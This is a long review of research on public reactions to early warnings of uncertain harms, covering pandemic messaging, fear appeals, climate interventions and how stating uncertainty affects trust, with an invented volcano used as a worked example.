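# How the public reacts to early, specific warnings of large and uncertain risks

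## What counts as an early and specific warning, and how reactions are measured

An early warning is a public statement about a harm that is still uncertain, made while people have time to prepare. The lead time may be days, as with a hurricane, or decades, as with climate change. Epidemiologists, seismologists, climate scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have all issued such warnings. They had to decide how long to wait for better evidence and how specific to be about what might happen, how likely it was, when it might happen, and what people should do. Psychologists, communication researchers and disaster sociologists have studied how the public reacts to those decisions. They study different hazards with different methods, and often use a single term, such as "trust" or "risk perception", to mean several different things.

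### The forecaster's choice

In *Bird Flu* (Perspectives in Health, 2005), the risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard described the position of health officials facing the H5N1 bird flu virus. Experts thought an H5N1 pandemic quite likely, and estimates of the possible deaths ranged from 2 million to nearly 100 million. But the virus could also disappear, as swine flu had in 1976, or cause only mild disease. Officials risked blame for frightening people needlessly if they sounded the alarm, and for leaving people unprepared if they kept quiet. In a text hosted by ORAU, a US university consortium, Sandman illustrates both risks with an official who noticed foreigners taking flying lessons and has to explain afterwards why he did nothing, and another who treated an odd case of chickenpox as possible smallpox and has to explain the overreaction.

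One view, which we can call the preparation view, is that early and concrete warnings lead people to stock up, help their schools and employers plan, and support public spending on preparedness. It also holds that people who have had time to get used to the idea are more likely to follow advice once the harm arrives. Sandman and Lanard add that officials who inform the public late lose credibility when they need it most. Sandman also says that people usually overreact temporarily when they first hear frightening news, and thinks it better that they do so before the crisis. Official advice has largely followed this view, and WHO (2005) recommends announcing disease outbreaks as early as possible.

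The alarm view, which starts from the same facts, is that a loud warning may cause fear and economic damage long before anyone can tell whether the harm is coming. Some officials also fear panic or disorder. If the harm never comes, the forecaster looks incompetent or manipulative, and people are more sceptical of the next warning. Sandman himself concedes much of this. He reports that clients who admitted uncertainty reasonably well still often suffered reputational damage when they proved wrong, which he attributes largely to misperception and faulty memory among journalists and the public.

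The preparation view relies mostly on cases in which the harm arrives, and the alarm view on cases in which it does not, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which will happen. If a harm has a probability of 10%, about nine in ten such warnings will be false alarms (warnings that the harm does not follow, whether or not issuing them was justified). The reaction to false alarms therefore matters in most cases, while nearly all the deaths occur in the other cases. The two views disagree on three factual questions: whether people forgive a false alarm that was reasonable when issued, whether early fear leads to preparation or merely lingers, and whether people are angrier after a harm they were not warned about than after a false alarm.

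### The four parts of specificity

Specificity is how much a warning commits its author to. A warning can be specific about four things: the kind of harm, its probability, its date or place, and the action advised. The table shows a warning about an invented volcano, with these made specific one at a time.

| Part made specific | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| None | Scientists fear that Mount Hessel could cause serious trouble for the region in the future. Residents should stay alert. |
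| Kind of harm | Scientists fear that Mount Hessel could erupt in the future and bury houses in the region under fast mudflows. Residents should stay alert. |
| Probability | Scientists see a 1 in 10 chance that Mount Hessel will cause serious trouble for the region in the future. Residents should stay alert. |
| Date and place | Scientists fear that Mount Hessel could cause serious trouble for the town of Port Arden before the end of 2035. Residents should stay alert. |
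| Advised action | Scientists fear that Mount Hessel could cause serious trouble for the region in the future. Residents should agree on a route to high ground and keep three days' water at home. |
| All four | Scientists see a 1 in 10 chance that Mount Hessel will erupt before the end of 2035 and bury houses in Port Arden under fast mudflows. Residents should agree on a route to high ground and keep three days' water at home. |

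The parts of a warning can be separated in theory, though not perfectly, because a 1 in 10 chance "in the future" means little without a stated period. How early the warning comes is another variable, since an observatory could issue any of these texts in 2027 or in 2034.

A warning can be specific without being frightening. "1 in 10" is as specific as "9 in 10", and a precise warning of light ashfall is milder than a vague warning of catastrophe. In CIDRAP's *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario*, Sandman advises officials to keep the harm separate from its probability. They should describe the worst case as vividly as it deserves and never imply that it is likely. His counterexample is President George W. Bush, who claimed before the invasion of Iraq to be nearly certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Sandman argues that Bush should have said he could not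 confirm this but found even a small chance of it unacceptable.

A specific warning can include stated uncertainty, meaning an explicit admission of what the forecaster does not know. A forecaster who puts the probability of an event "between 2% and 20%" admits a good deal of uncertainty, but still makes a more definite claim than one who says the event "could" happen.

Emergency managers have their own checklists, which differ on whether a warning should include probability. The list on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, has five elements: source, hazard and impacts, location, guidance and time. It leaves out how likely the event is. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) includes likelihood and magnitude, and in its advice on chemical hazards it asks officials to convey the chance in simple terms whenever it is below 100%. Leaving out probability does limited damage when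 a flood crest is three hours upstream, but it removes a large part of the message when the harm is decades away and may never happen.

### What a warning can change

A warning can affect at least seven things: perceived risk, worry, trust in the forecaster's competence, trust in the forecaster's honesty, anger, behaviour and unrest. Studies often combine several of these into one score.

Perceived risk is a belief about how likely and how bad a harm is, while worry is a feeling. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) asked 1,352 US adults separate questions about each, with every person rating one hazard (tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air). On five-point scales, the severity of the consequences averaged 3.58 among people asked about perceived risk first, and concern, worry and fear averaged 2.79 among people asked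 about those feelings first. People can apparently think a hazard is serious without being very afraid of it. Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% called it that risky for the average American.

Trust is the belief that a source is competent and honest, and the public rates those two qualities differently. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists honest. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes the questionnaire, which had separate scales running from "very inexpert"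 to "very expert" and from "very dishonest" to "very honest". A warning could plausibly change a source's rating on one scale but not the other. A forecaster who honestly gives a disaster a 1 in 10 chance may look less competent if it doesn't happen. An official who says a danger is under control, but privately doubts it, is being dishonest, whatever the public thinks of the official's expertise.

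Anger is hostility towards someone held responsible for a harm, a risk or a deception. People can feel fear without blaming anyone, so a measure that combines the two is of little use here. *The Public's Risk Information Seeking and Avoidance in China*, a COVID-19 study, combined answers about feeling worried, scared and angry with a general question on negative feelings to produce a single score. The answers were consistent enough with each other for the study's purpose, but readers cannot tell from the score whether people feared the virus or resented the authorities. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* similarly combined likelihood, seriousness and concern into one index for climate change.

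Behaviour means what people do, such as buying supplies, leaving town, changing jobs or voting. Surveys mostly record what people say they would do. Unrest means collective protest, disorder or violence, and surveys are close to useless for measuring it. If one adult in a thousand would join a riot, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two of them, too few to notice. In a country of 50 million adults, the same share is 50,000 people, so a poll could show calm on average and miss the potential rioters who matter to the police.

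### Three kinds of evidence

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one in March 2024, which is described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* and by ScienceBlog. Their 2,440 US adults read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the dates. Survey experiments isolate the effect of one part of a warning better than any other method. But respondents typically read the text once, alone, and answer minutes later, so these experiments don't measure how people react after hearing a warning for years, arguing about it with relatives, or seeing the forecast fail.

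Before-and-after polls ask the public the same questions at different times, so they can measure reactions to real events. In the surveys behind *An anchor in troubled times*, 67% of respondents in September 2019 gave scientists' expertise as a reason for trusting them, and 71% did in November 2020. For integrity, meaning that scientists work by rules and standards, the figure rose from 55% to 64%. The two kinds of trust rose by different amounts, which supports measuring them separately. The cause is harder to establish, because the pandemic, the restrictions, the vaccine research and many television appearances by scientists all came between the two surveys. The same difficulty affects *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, which found more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023 but little change between the last two rounds. Warnings, new products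 or news about jobs may have caused the rise.

Question order can also affect poll results. Meier and Song varied only the order of their questions. The average answer to "How risky is it?" was 4.08 when the question came first and 3.74 when it followed the detailed questions, although respondents had learned nothing new about the hazard. An apparent change in public opinion between two polls with different questionnaires may therefore be only an effect of question order.

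Histories of real episodes are the main source of evidence on unrest, on actions that take money, time or effort, and on what happens years after a warning. A historian can follow a forecast from its first publication to the later inquiry, but can't observe how people would have reacted to a different warning, such as a quieter one about swine flu in 1976. People also write books about disasters that someone predicted and about spectacular false alarms, while modest warnings that were heeded and then forgotten leave little trace. Histories can therefore show that a reaction is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

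### Reading the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people read the Mount Hessel warning with a date and another 1,000 read it without one. In the first group, 46% then say they are very worried, compared with 40% in the second. The difference is 6 percentage points. It might appear in a press release as a 15% increase, because 6 is 15% of 40. With groups this large, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from about 2 to 10 points. With 200 people in each group, it would run from about −4 to 16, and the researchers could not rule out that the date had no effect.

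Many studies report averages on a rating scale instead. A rise in worry from 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale is hard to judge without knowing how widely the answers spread. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and call the result Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* treats these labels as arbitrary and offers a more intuitive reading. Applied here, it is how often a randomly chosen person who saw the date would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who did not. This would happen 50 times in 100 if the date had no effect, and about 56 times in 100 if *d* were 0.2 and the answers followed a bell curve. The question-order effect in Meier and Song's experiment works out to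 a *d* of roughly 0.32, or about 59 times in 100.

*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that even an effect as small as a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1, can matter when it repeats over many occasions, and people hear about a looming danger many times. An average can also hide how a change is spread across people. The rise from 3.0 to 3.2 could mean that everybody became slightly more worried, or that nine people in ten did not react and the tenth jumped by two full points. This distinction may not matter for worry, but it does for anger, where the same average could reflect mild annoyance across the public or fury in a small group.

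### A question that few studies address whole

The ideal study would vary how early a warning comes and how specific it is, then measure anger immediately and again after the harm has either occurred or failed to occur. Few studies even vary both together and measure anger at all. Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah, made a related complaint in Medical Xpress (2016) that researchers on environmental hazards tend to study one or two of the questions of when to warn, whom to warn and what to advise, but seldom all three. The older literature is large. According to Focus on Floods' *Communication of emergency public warnings* (2013), a 1990 assessment by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen covered more than 200 studies. But that assessment deals with emergencies, where people must act soon and soon learn whether the warning was right.

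Much of the answer therefore has to be pieced together from experiments on dates in one field, studies of false alarms in another, and the history of public anger in a third. This assumes that reactions to one hazard carry over to another, and that the effect of one feature of a warning does not depend much on its other features. The second assumption is shakier. For example, a named date may do a forecaster little harm if it is next week but a lot if it is fifteen years away, because critics then have fifteen years to point out that nothing has happened.

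## How people react to warnings of large, distant harm

Someone can accept that an earthquake will probably strike within thirty years and still not bolt the house to its foundation. Studies by disaster researchers and psychologists suggest that people make several separate judgements between hearing a warning and acting on it, and that a distant harm gives them reasons to stop before they act. Once a warning is moderately frightening, showing people something useful to do seems to prompt more action than frightening them further, which seems to add little.

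### From hearing a warning to acting on it

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) divides how people respond to a warning into stages. It draws on studies of how people responded to floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents.

People first have to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. Each step can fail for ordinary reasons. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings that didn't reach residents listening to Spanish-language stations. Words such as "hypocenter" and "millirem" mean little to many people. People who understand the warning then form beliefs about the threat and the available protective measures. They also form beliefs about the authorities, scientists and neighbours involved, including who is competent, who is honest, and whose job it is to protect the household.

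People use these beliefs to answer five questions. The table applies the questions to Mount Hessel, the invented volcano above Port Arden, with answers a resident might give.

| Stage | Question | Mudflow expected tonight | Eruption possible within decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Yes, the river is already grey with ash | Scientists think so, but the mountain looks the same as ever |
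| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Yes, my house stands by the river | Perhaps, if I still live here then |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Drive or walk to high ground | Move away, buy insurance, learn a route, or leave it to the government |
| Protective action assessment | What is best? | Walk, because the road will jam | Hard to say without knowing when or how big |
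| Implementation | Do I need to do it now? | Yes | No |

Lindell and Perry don't claim that everyone works through the stages in order. A highly credible source, or one with the power to compel people, may get immediate compliance without explaining anything. Otherwise, the more of these questions a warning leaves open, the more time people spend looking for answers instead of protecting themselves. Lindell and Perry also note that panic is rare in disasters, and that people who respond badly more often lack information than the ability to think clearly.

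### Where slow threats drop out

People may fail to recognize a slow threat because they tend to go on treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary. A tornado has a visible funnel and a roar like a freight train, while a volcano that may erupt in twenty years can look like any other mountain. People who do recognize the threat then ask what it would do to them personally, and they find the answer less compelling when the consequences are far in the future.

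Warnings probably fail most often at the last question, whether to act now. Protective measures take money and time that people would rather spend on something else, so they delay until the danger seems close enough to justify the disruption. Many people in the path of a hurricane wait until the last minute, even though they know it is days away at most. Lindell and Perry consider procrastination a worse problem with long-term hazards, because officials can't give even an approximate deadline. They give the example of a forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within the next 30 years.

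People can easily justify delay under such a forecast because the risk in any one year is small. If the risk is the same every year, 67% over 30 years works out to about 3.6% a year. Someone who puts off bolting down the house until next year will avoid an earthquake in the meantime about 96 times in 100, and can then reason the same way again. But a resident who keeps postponing for 30 years will probably experience the earthquake in an unbolted house.

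A general awareness campaign that names no particular time or place also gives people little reason to look for information, and Lindell and Perry expect them to monitor the situation passively instead. By contrast, after the first eruptions of ash and steam at Mount St. Helens, many nearby residents checked the radio four or more times a day. People who monitor passively may still have time to act on a hurricane, because they start looking for information when a storm approaches, but with an earthquake they don't start until it happens.

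When a poll finds widespread belief in a distant threat, many of the believers may therefore be people who would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the last. Stating the danger more loudly or more often would repeat what they already accept, that the threat is real.

Most studies reviewed by Lindell and Perry found that people who saw a higher risk were more likely to evacuate or to prepare for the long term, but several found no relationship, so how much perceived risk matters is somewhat uncertain. Beliefs about the protective measure can matter as much as beliefs about the hazard, or more. People are more likely to adopt a measure if they think it will protect them and their property, or if it has other uses. Cost and effort had only small and statistically unreliable effects, possibly because the studies mostly covered cheap measures. Early researchers in earthquake-prone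 areas attributed low preparation to residents' belief that the federal government was mainly responsible for dealing with earthquakes.

One weakness of the model is that few studies have tested a whole causal chain it predicts, such as the one from living near a hazard to experiencing it, then to perceiving risk, and then to preparing. Those few found that the intermediate steps explained only part of the effect. Another weakness is that much of the evidence comes from emergencies that unfold over hours or days. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) adds that people differ systematically in whether they look for information, avoid it or check it, and that these differences often determine whether a message informs or confuses them. When a harm is decades away, avoiding the subject has no short-term downside for a person.

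### Dread, distance and the supply of worry

People can react very differently to two hazards that would kill the same number of people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues explained this with two dimensions of perceived risk. *Dread* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and capable of killing many people at once. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scores high on both, while driving a car scores low on both even though it kills many people.

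Lindell and Perry find the dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity useful for explaining reactions to many technologies. They think it less clear how these affect responses to an imminent flood or storm, where researchers have mostly asked what people expect to happen to themselves. In an earlier study, Lindell had residents rate a volcanic eruption, a toxic release from a railway tank car and a radioactive release from a nuclear plant. The results suggested that people worked out the likely personal harm from their beliefs about how fast the impact would come, how far it would reach and how long it would last. If so, residents who get a warning that leaves out the kind of harm may fill in these details from what they already believe about volcanoes or reactors. Dread may also explain differences between hazards better than differences between people. An official can't predict which households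 will prepare for a nuclear accident or a flood just from knowing that the public dreads nuclear accidents more.

A harm is psychologically distant when it feels far away in time or space, or seems likely to happen to other kinds of people. If this distance weakens warnings, a warning should have more effect when it brings the harm closer, for example by describing local damage within the reader's lifetime. Disaster research offers some support for this. People who live near a hazard or have experienced it tend to expect more harm from it, although they are often poor at telling whether their own house lies in a risk area. But people who live near a volcano differ from those who live far away in many other ways, so an experiment is a better test.

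*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A message designed to make climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any of the ten other messages tested. The same message appeared to reduce the number of trees that participants earned through a tedious task. Reducing psychological distance therefore seems to have a real but small effect on what people believe, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it makes them work harder.

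The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about a new danger displaces worry about an old one. This matters for warnings of distant harm because there is usually a nearer danger in the news. Part of the idea has fairly good support. Lindell and Perry list competing demands on attention among the things that determine whether people heed a warning. They also report that how often a hazard comes to mind (its "intrusiveness") predicted earthquake preparation independently of how much personal risk people perceived. A threat that drops out of the news and conversation may therefore lose some of its effect on behaviour, even if people's opinion of it stays the same.

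The claim that people have a fixed supply of worry is much stronger than the claim that dangers compete for their attention, and some of the evidence people might offer for it is weak. If climate change slips from second to fifth place in a poll about the country's most important problem during a recession, people could be just as worried about it as before, because the economy's rise in the ranking pushes other problems down. Comparing different people doesn't help, since some worry about everything and others about very little. A proper test would measure the same people's worry about several dangers on separate scales, before and after a new danger appears. Without such results, a forecaster has little reason to withhold a warning for fear of using up the public's worry.

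### Fear with and without a way out

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a serious threat. Health campaigns use fear appeals against smoking and drunk driving, and an early warning of a large harm often amounts to one whether or not its author intended it. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known account of when they work, the Extended Parallel Process Model, in 1992. It depends on *efficacy*, the belief that an available action works and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. The model has four steps:

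1. People judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they find it trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the rest of the message.
2. If the threat frightens them, they judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could manage it (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy is high, they try to control the danger by taking the action.
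4. If efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead. They deny the threat, avoid the subject, or decide that the messenger is manipulating them.

If a resident of Port Arden reads that mudflows could bury the town and that a marked path leads to high ground in ten minutes, the model predicts that they will learn the path. If they read only about the mudflows and know of no way to escape, it predicts that they will stop reading. A more vivid description of the mudflows would then make them more likely to stop, because they would have more fear to get rid of.

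The strong version of this prediction is that frightening people without telling them how to protect themselves makes them less likely to adopt the recommended behaviour. The weak version is that such a message just works less well. The difference matters for early warnings because forecasters often have good evidence for a threat years before anyone has a good remedy.

### What the experiments on fear appeals found

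*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that saw a fear appeal with a group that saw a less frightening message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). At that size, a person picked at random from the fear-appeal group would be closer to the recommended position than one picked from the comparison group about 58 times in 100.

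| Type of fear appeal | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| On the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

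Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one, which supports the weak version of the efficacy prediction. The strong version failed, because appeals without the statement still moved people in the intended direction on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

That conclusion is about averages over groups of studies, and some individual studies found the opposite. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, a frightening message made 52 smokers much less likely to follow the advice (*d* = −1.57). Luck can produce odd results in small samples, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between results in the meta-analysis. The rest presumably reflects real differences between messages, audiences and behaviours. Some fear appeals may well backfire, even though the researchers couldn't identify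 a category that does so reliably.

The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is also flawed, because the messages came mostly from different studies that differed in other ways. A few experiments tested both kinds of message. Wong and Cappella (2009) found no effect of threat (*d* = −0.01) among 277 people who received no efficacy statement, and a large effect (*d* = 0.81) among 278 who did. Ordoñana and colleagues (2009) found nearly the same effect with an efficacy message (*d* = 0.52) as without one (*d* = 0.59), though each group had fewer than 50 people. Efficacy statements probably help, but how much varies greatly from case to case.

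In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages were no more or less persuasive than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear appeals reach a maximum effect, beyond which more fear adds nothing. This finding is tentative because the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. Still, it gives forecasters little reason to expect that more frightening images will prompt more action.

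The results on personal relevance may matter more for distant harms. Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk changed behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63. This fits Lindell and Perry's second question, whether the threat calls for protecting oneself. Someone warning of a catastrophe thirty years away can easily convey its severity but can seldom tell particular readers that they are likely to be among the victims.

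The meta-analysis is a less certain guide to early warnings than its size suggests. In about four in five samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day people saw the message, and in only 27 did they measure it more than two weeks later. The effects in those 27 samples were no smaller, but two weeks is very short compared with thirty years. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, where people can often reduce their own risk considerably by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Researchers measured fear in only 71 samples. In those, it rose by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00), a large increase that accompanied a modest change in attitudes and behaviour.

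### Frightening messages about climate change

Climate change is closer to being a large, slow harm that no individual can prevent. Some researchers have argued that "doom and gloom" messages spur people to act, and others that they demoralise people into doing nothing. The 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues tested this directly, along with ten other approaches proposed by behavioural scientists. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary text. The "doom and gloom" intervention described the consequences of climate change in a way intended to produce negative emotions.

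All participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. The last task was tedious: they could screen pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page completed, up to eight.

The doom message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, the largest effect of any intervention on any outcome. But it also appeared to reduce tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policy among people with low to moderate initial belief in climate change. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points out of 100, when participants wrote a letter about what they were doing against climate change, to be read in the future by a child close to them. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

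The drop in tree planting may reflect either discouragement or fatigue. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention the possibility that doom paralyses people, since vivid consequences might make planting a few trees seem futile. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have had less patience left for the final task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting. The experiment therefore can't separate discouragement from fatigue. The result on sharing is easier to interpret. It shows that a forecaster could misjudge a frightening warning by seeing the rise in shares but not people's effort, which may not have risen.

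Stronger belief in a threat also doesn't guarantee more effort. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) compared 51,224 liberals and conservatives in 60 countries. Liberals believed more strongly in climate change (*d* = 0.35) and gave more support to climate policies (*d* = 0.27), but there was no statistically significant difference in how many trees the two groups earned. Belief was a poor guide to what large groups would do when the task took effort, although individual participants in the 63-country experiment who believed more or supported more policies tended to earn more trees.

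Hopeful messages also had mixed effects. Some tell people that others are already acting, or invite them to join in. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) examined three such messages in the climate experiment. None significantly raised belief in climate change, and only one, which described a growing trend, raised support for climate policy. The invitation to work together made people more willing to share the post but reduced tree planting, much as the doom message had. All three messages had been effective at changing behaviour in earlier American studies.

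Experts are not much better than anyone else at predicting these results. In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, or did better than a simple rule such as assuming that no intervention would have any effect. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident advice that fear always works or always paralyses people.

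### What advice about action adds

Advice helps mainly with the later questions in Lindell and Perry's sequence. It tells people what they could do, and it can offer a step small enough to take this week, even if the harm is decades away. The meta-analysis suggests choosing actions people need to take only once, such as buying insurance or strapping down a water heater, over habits they must keep up for years. Lindell and Perry recommend comparing how much protection each measure offers with the money, time, skill and cooperation from others it requires. A campaign can then begin with the measures that offer the most protection for the least effort and introduce the more demanding ones later. Advice also has to be complete enough to follow. Officials who tell residents to boil contaminated water often don't say whether they need boiled water for brushing teeth or washing dishes.

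Individuals can sometimes protect themselves from harms as large as climate change, for instance by moving out of a flood plain, but they can't prevent them. One household can't noticeably lower the sea by driving less. Telling its members that they can would be false, and they might not believe it. For these harms, efficacy has to mean the belief that people can succeed together or through their governments. In the climate experiment, a message about effective collective action raised support for climate policy among people with moderate to high initial belief. It did not increase tree planting, but that may be the wrong test, since a vote or a letter to a legislator can do more about a national policy than the several minutes of number screening in the tree-planting task.

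In the earthquake research, residents who thought protection was the federal government's job prepared less. That was a mistake where a few bolts would have saved the house. But if only governments can prevent a harm, that belief is correct, and people who buy nothing and change no habits may still have understood the warning. Support for public measures is then a better sign than private preparation of whether the warning worked.

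When a forecaster can't recommend anything useful, Witte's model predicts that frightened people will avoid thinking about the threat. Fear appeals without efficacy statements had a positive effect on average, but this is only partly reassuring, because the studies still recommended some behaviour, and many participants probably already knew how to stop smoking or get vaccinated. A forecaster without a remedy can still say which institutions could reduce the harm and what decisions they face. People can then demand action from those institutions, but they can also blame them, and neither Tannenbaum and colleagues nor Vlasceanu and colleagues measured anger as an outcome.

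## What stating the uncertainty does to trust

Experiments suggest that whether admitting uncertainty makes forecasters look incompetent, as many of them fear, depends mostly on how they express it. Giving a numerical range lowers trust only slightly or not at all. Saying only that a figure is uncertain, or that the evidence for it is poor, lowers trust in the figure and sometimes in the people who produced it. A few experiments also suggest that admitting uncertainty at the start limits the loss of trust when worse news arrives later.

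### Four ways of being uncertain

An observatory watching Mount Hessel, the invented volcano, could express uncertainty in at least four ways.

| Form | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| Probability | There is a 20% chance that Mount Hessel will erupt before the end of 2035. |
| Range | There is a 20% chance (range 10% to 35%) that Mount Hessel will erupt before the end of 2035. |
| Verbal hedge | There is a 20% chance that Mount Hessel will erupt before the end of 2035. This figure is uncertain and could be higher or lower. |
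| Poor evidence | There is a 20% chance that Mount Hessel will erupt before the end of 2035. The evidence for this figure is weak, because we know of only two past eruptions. |

The observatory may be unsure whether the volcano will erupt but quite sure of the probability, just as a gambler is sure that a die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on a six. The range, the hedge and the remark about evidence all express doubt about the 20% figure. Researchers call a range or a hedge "direct" uncertainty, because it concerns the number, and doubts about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty. Most of the experiments keep the central figure the same and vary what accompanies it, so they test the effect of qualifying a figure but provide little evidence on whether to give one at all.

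### Ranges cost less trust than hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report it came from.

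The table shows the combined results of the first four experiments, as differences from the group that saw only the figure.

| Outcome | Range (*d*) | Verbal hedge (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If a random person who read the hedge were paired with a random person who read the bare figure, the one who read the hedge would trust the number less about 65 times in 100. For a person who read the range, it would be about 54 times in 100. Trust in the source fell less than trust in the number, and with a range it hardly changed.

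Small differences in wording affected how readers responded. Adding "estimated" or "around" did not make a number seem any more uncertain, so readers may not notice the uncertainty if a forecaster relies on these words to express it. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and trusted this about as much as the figure alone. They trusted the number less when they saw the range without the central figure, or saw the same range written as "±99,000". When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, the number seemed about as uncertain as before, perhaps because readers didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment statistics.

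The fourth experiment used figures on migration from the EU to the UK to test whether people react more strongly to stated uncertainty when they already dislike a number. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less to begin with, but the range and the hedge affected them in much the same way as everyone else.

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The 1,531 who answered the survey noticed the range, but it didn't change their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. They rated the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness almost as a single quality (correlation 0.80), so the experiment could not show much about trust in a forecaster who looks honest but incompetent.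 The article also had no explicit hedge, so the experiment only confirmed that ranges do little harm.

### The same test during a pandemic

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on a more frightening subject than unemployment statistics. Between March and May 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read that the percentage was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

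In a preprint with nearly the same title, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found smaller effects in the same direction. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.10 standard deviations, and the hedge lowered it by 0.18. The hedge also lowered trust in the source by 0.09, an effect too small to detect in any single country, while the range did not detectably lower it. In Australia, China, Japan, Mexico and Sweden, neither message made the number seem significantly more uncertain. The British and American samples reacted most clearly, which is a problem for the wider literature because it relies heavily on participants from those two countries.

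Early warnings are about the future, and people may find ignorance of the future more excusable. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 UK adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was about 591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Giving this wide range did not reduce trust in the number or its source. The hedge reduced trust in the number (*d* = 0.25) but not in its source, and it did so as much for forecasts as for current figures.

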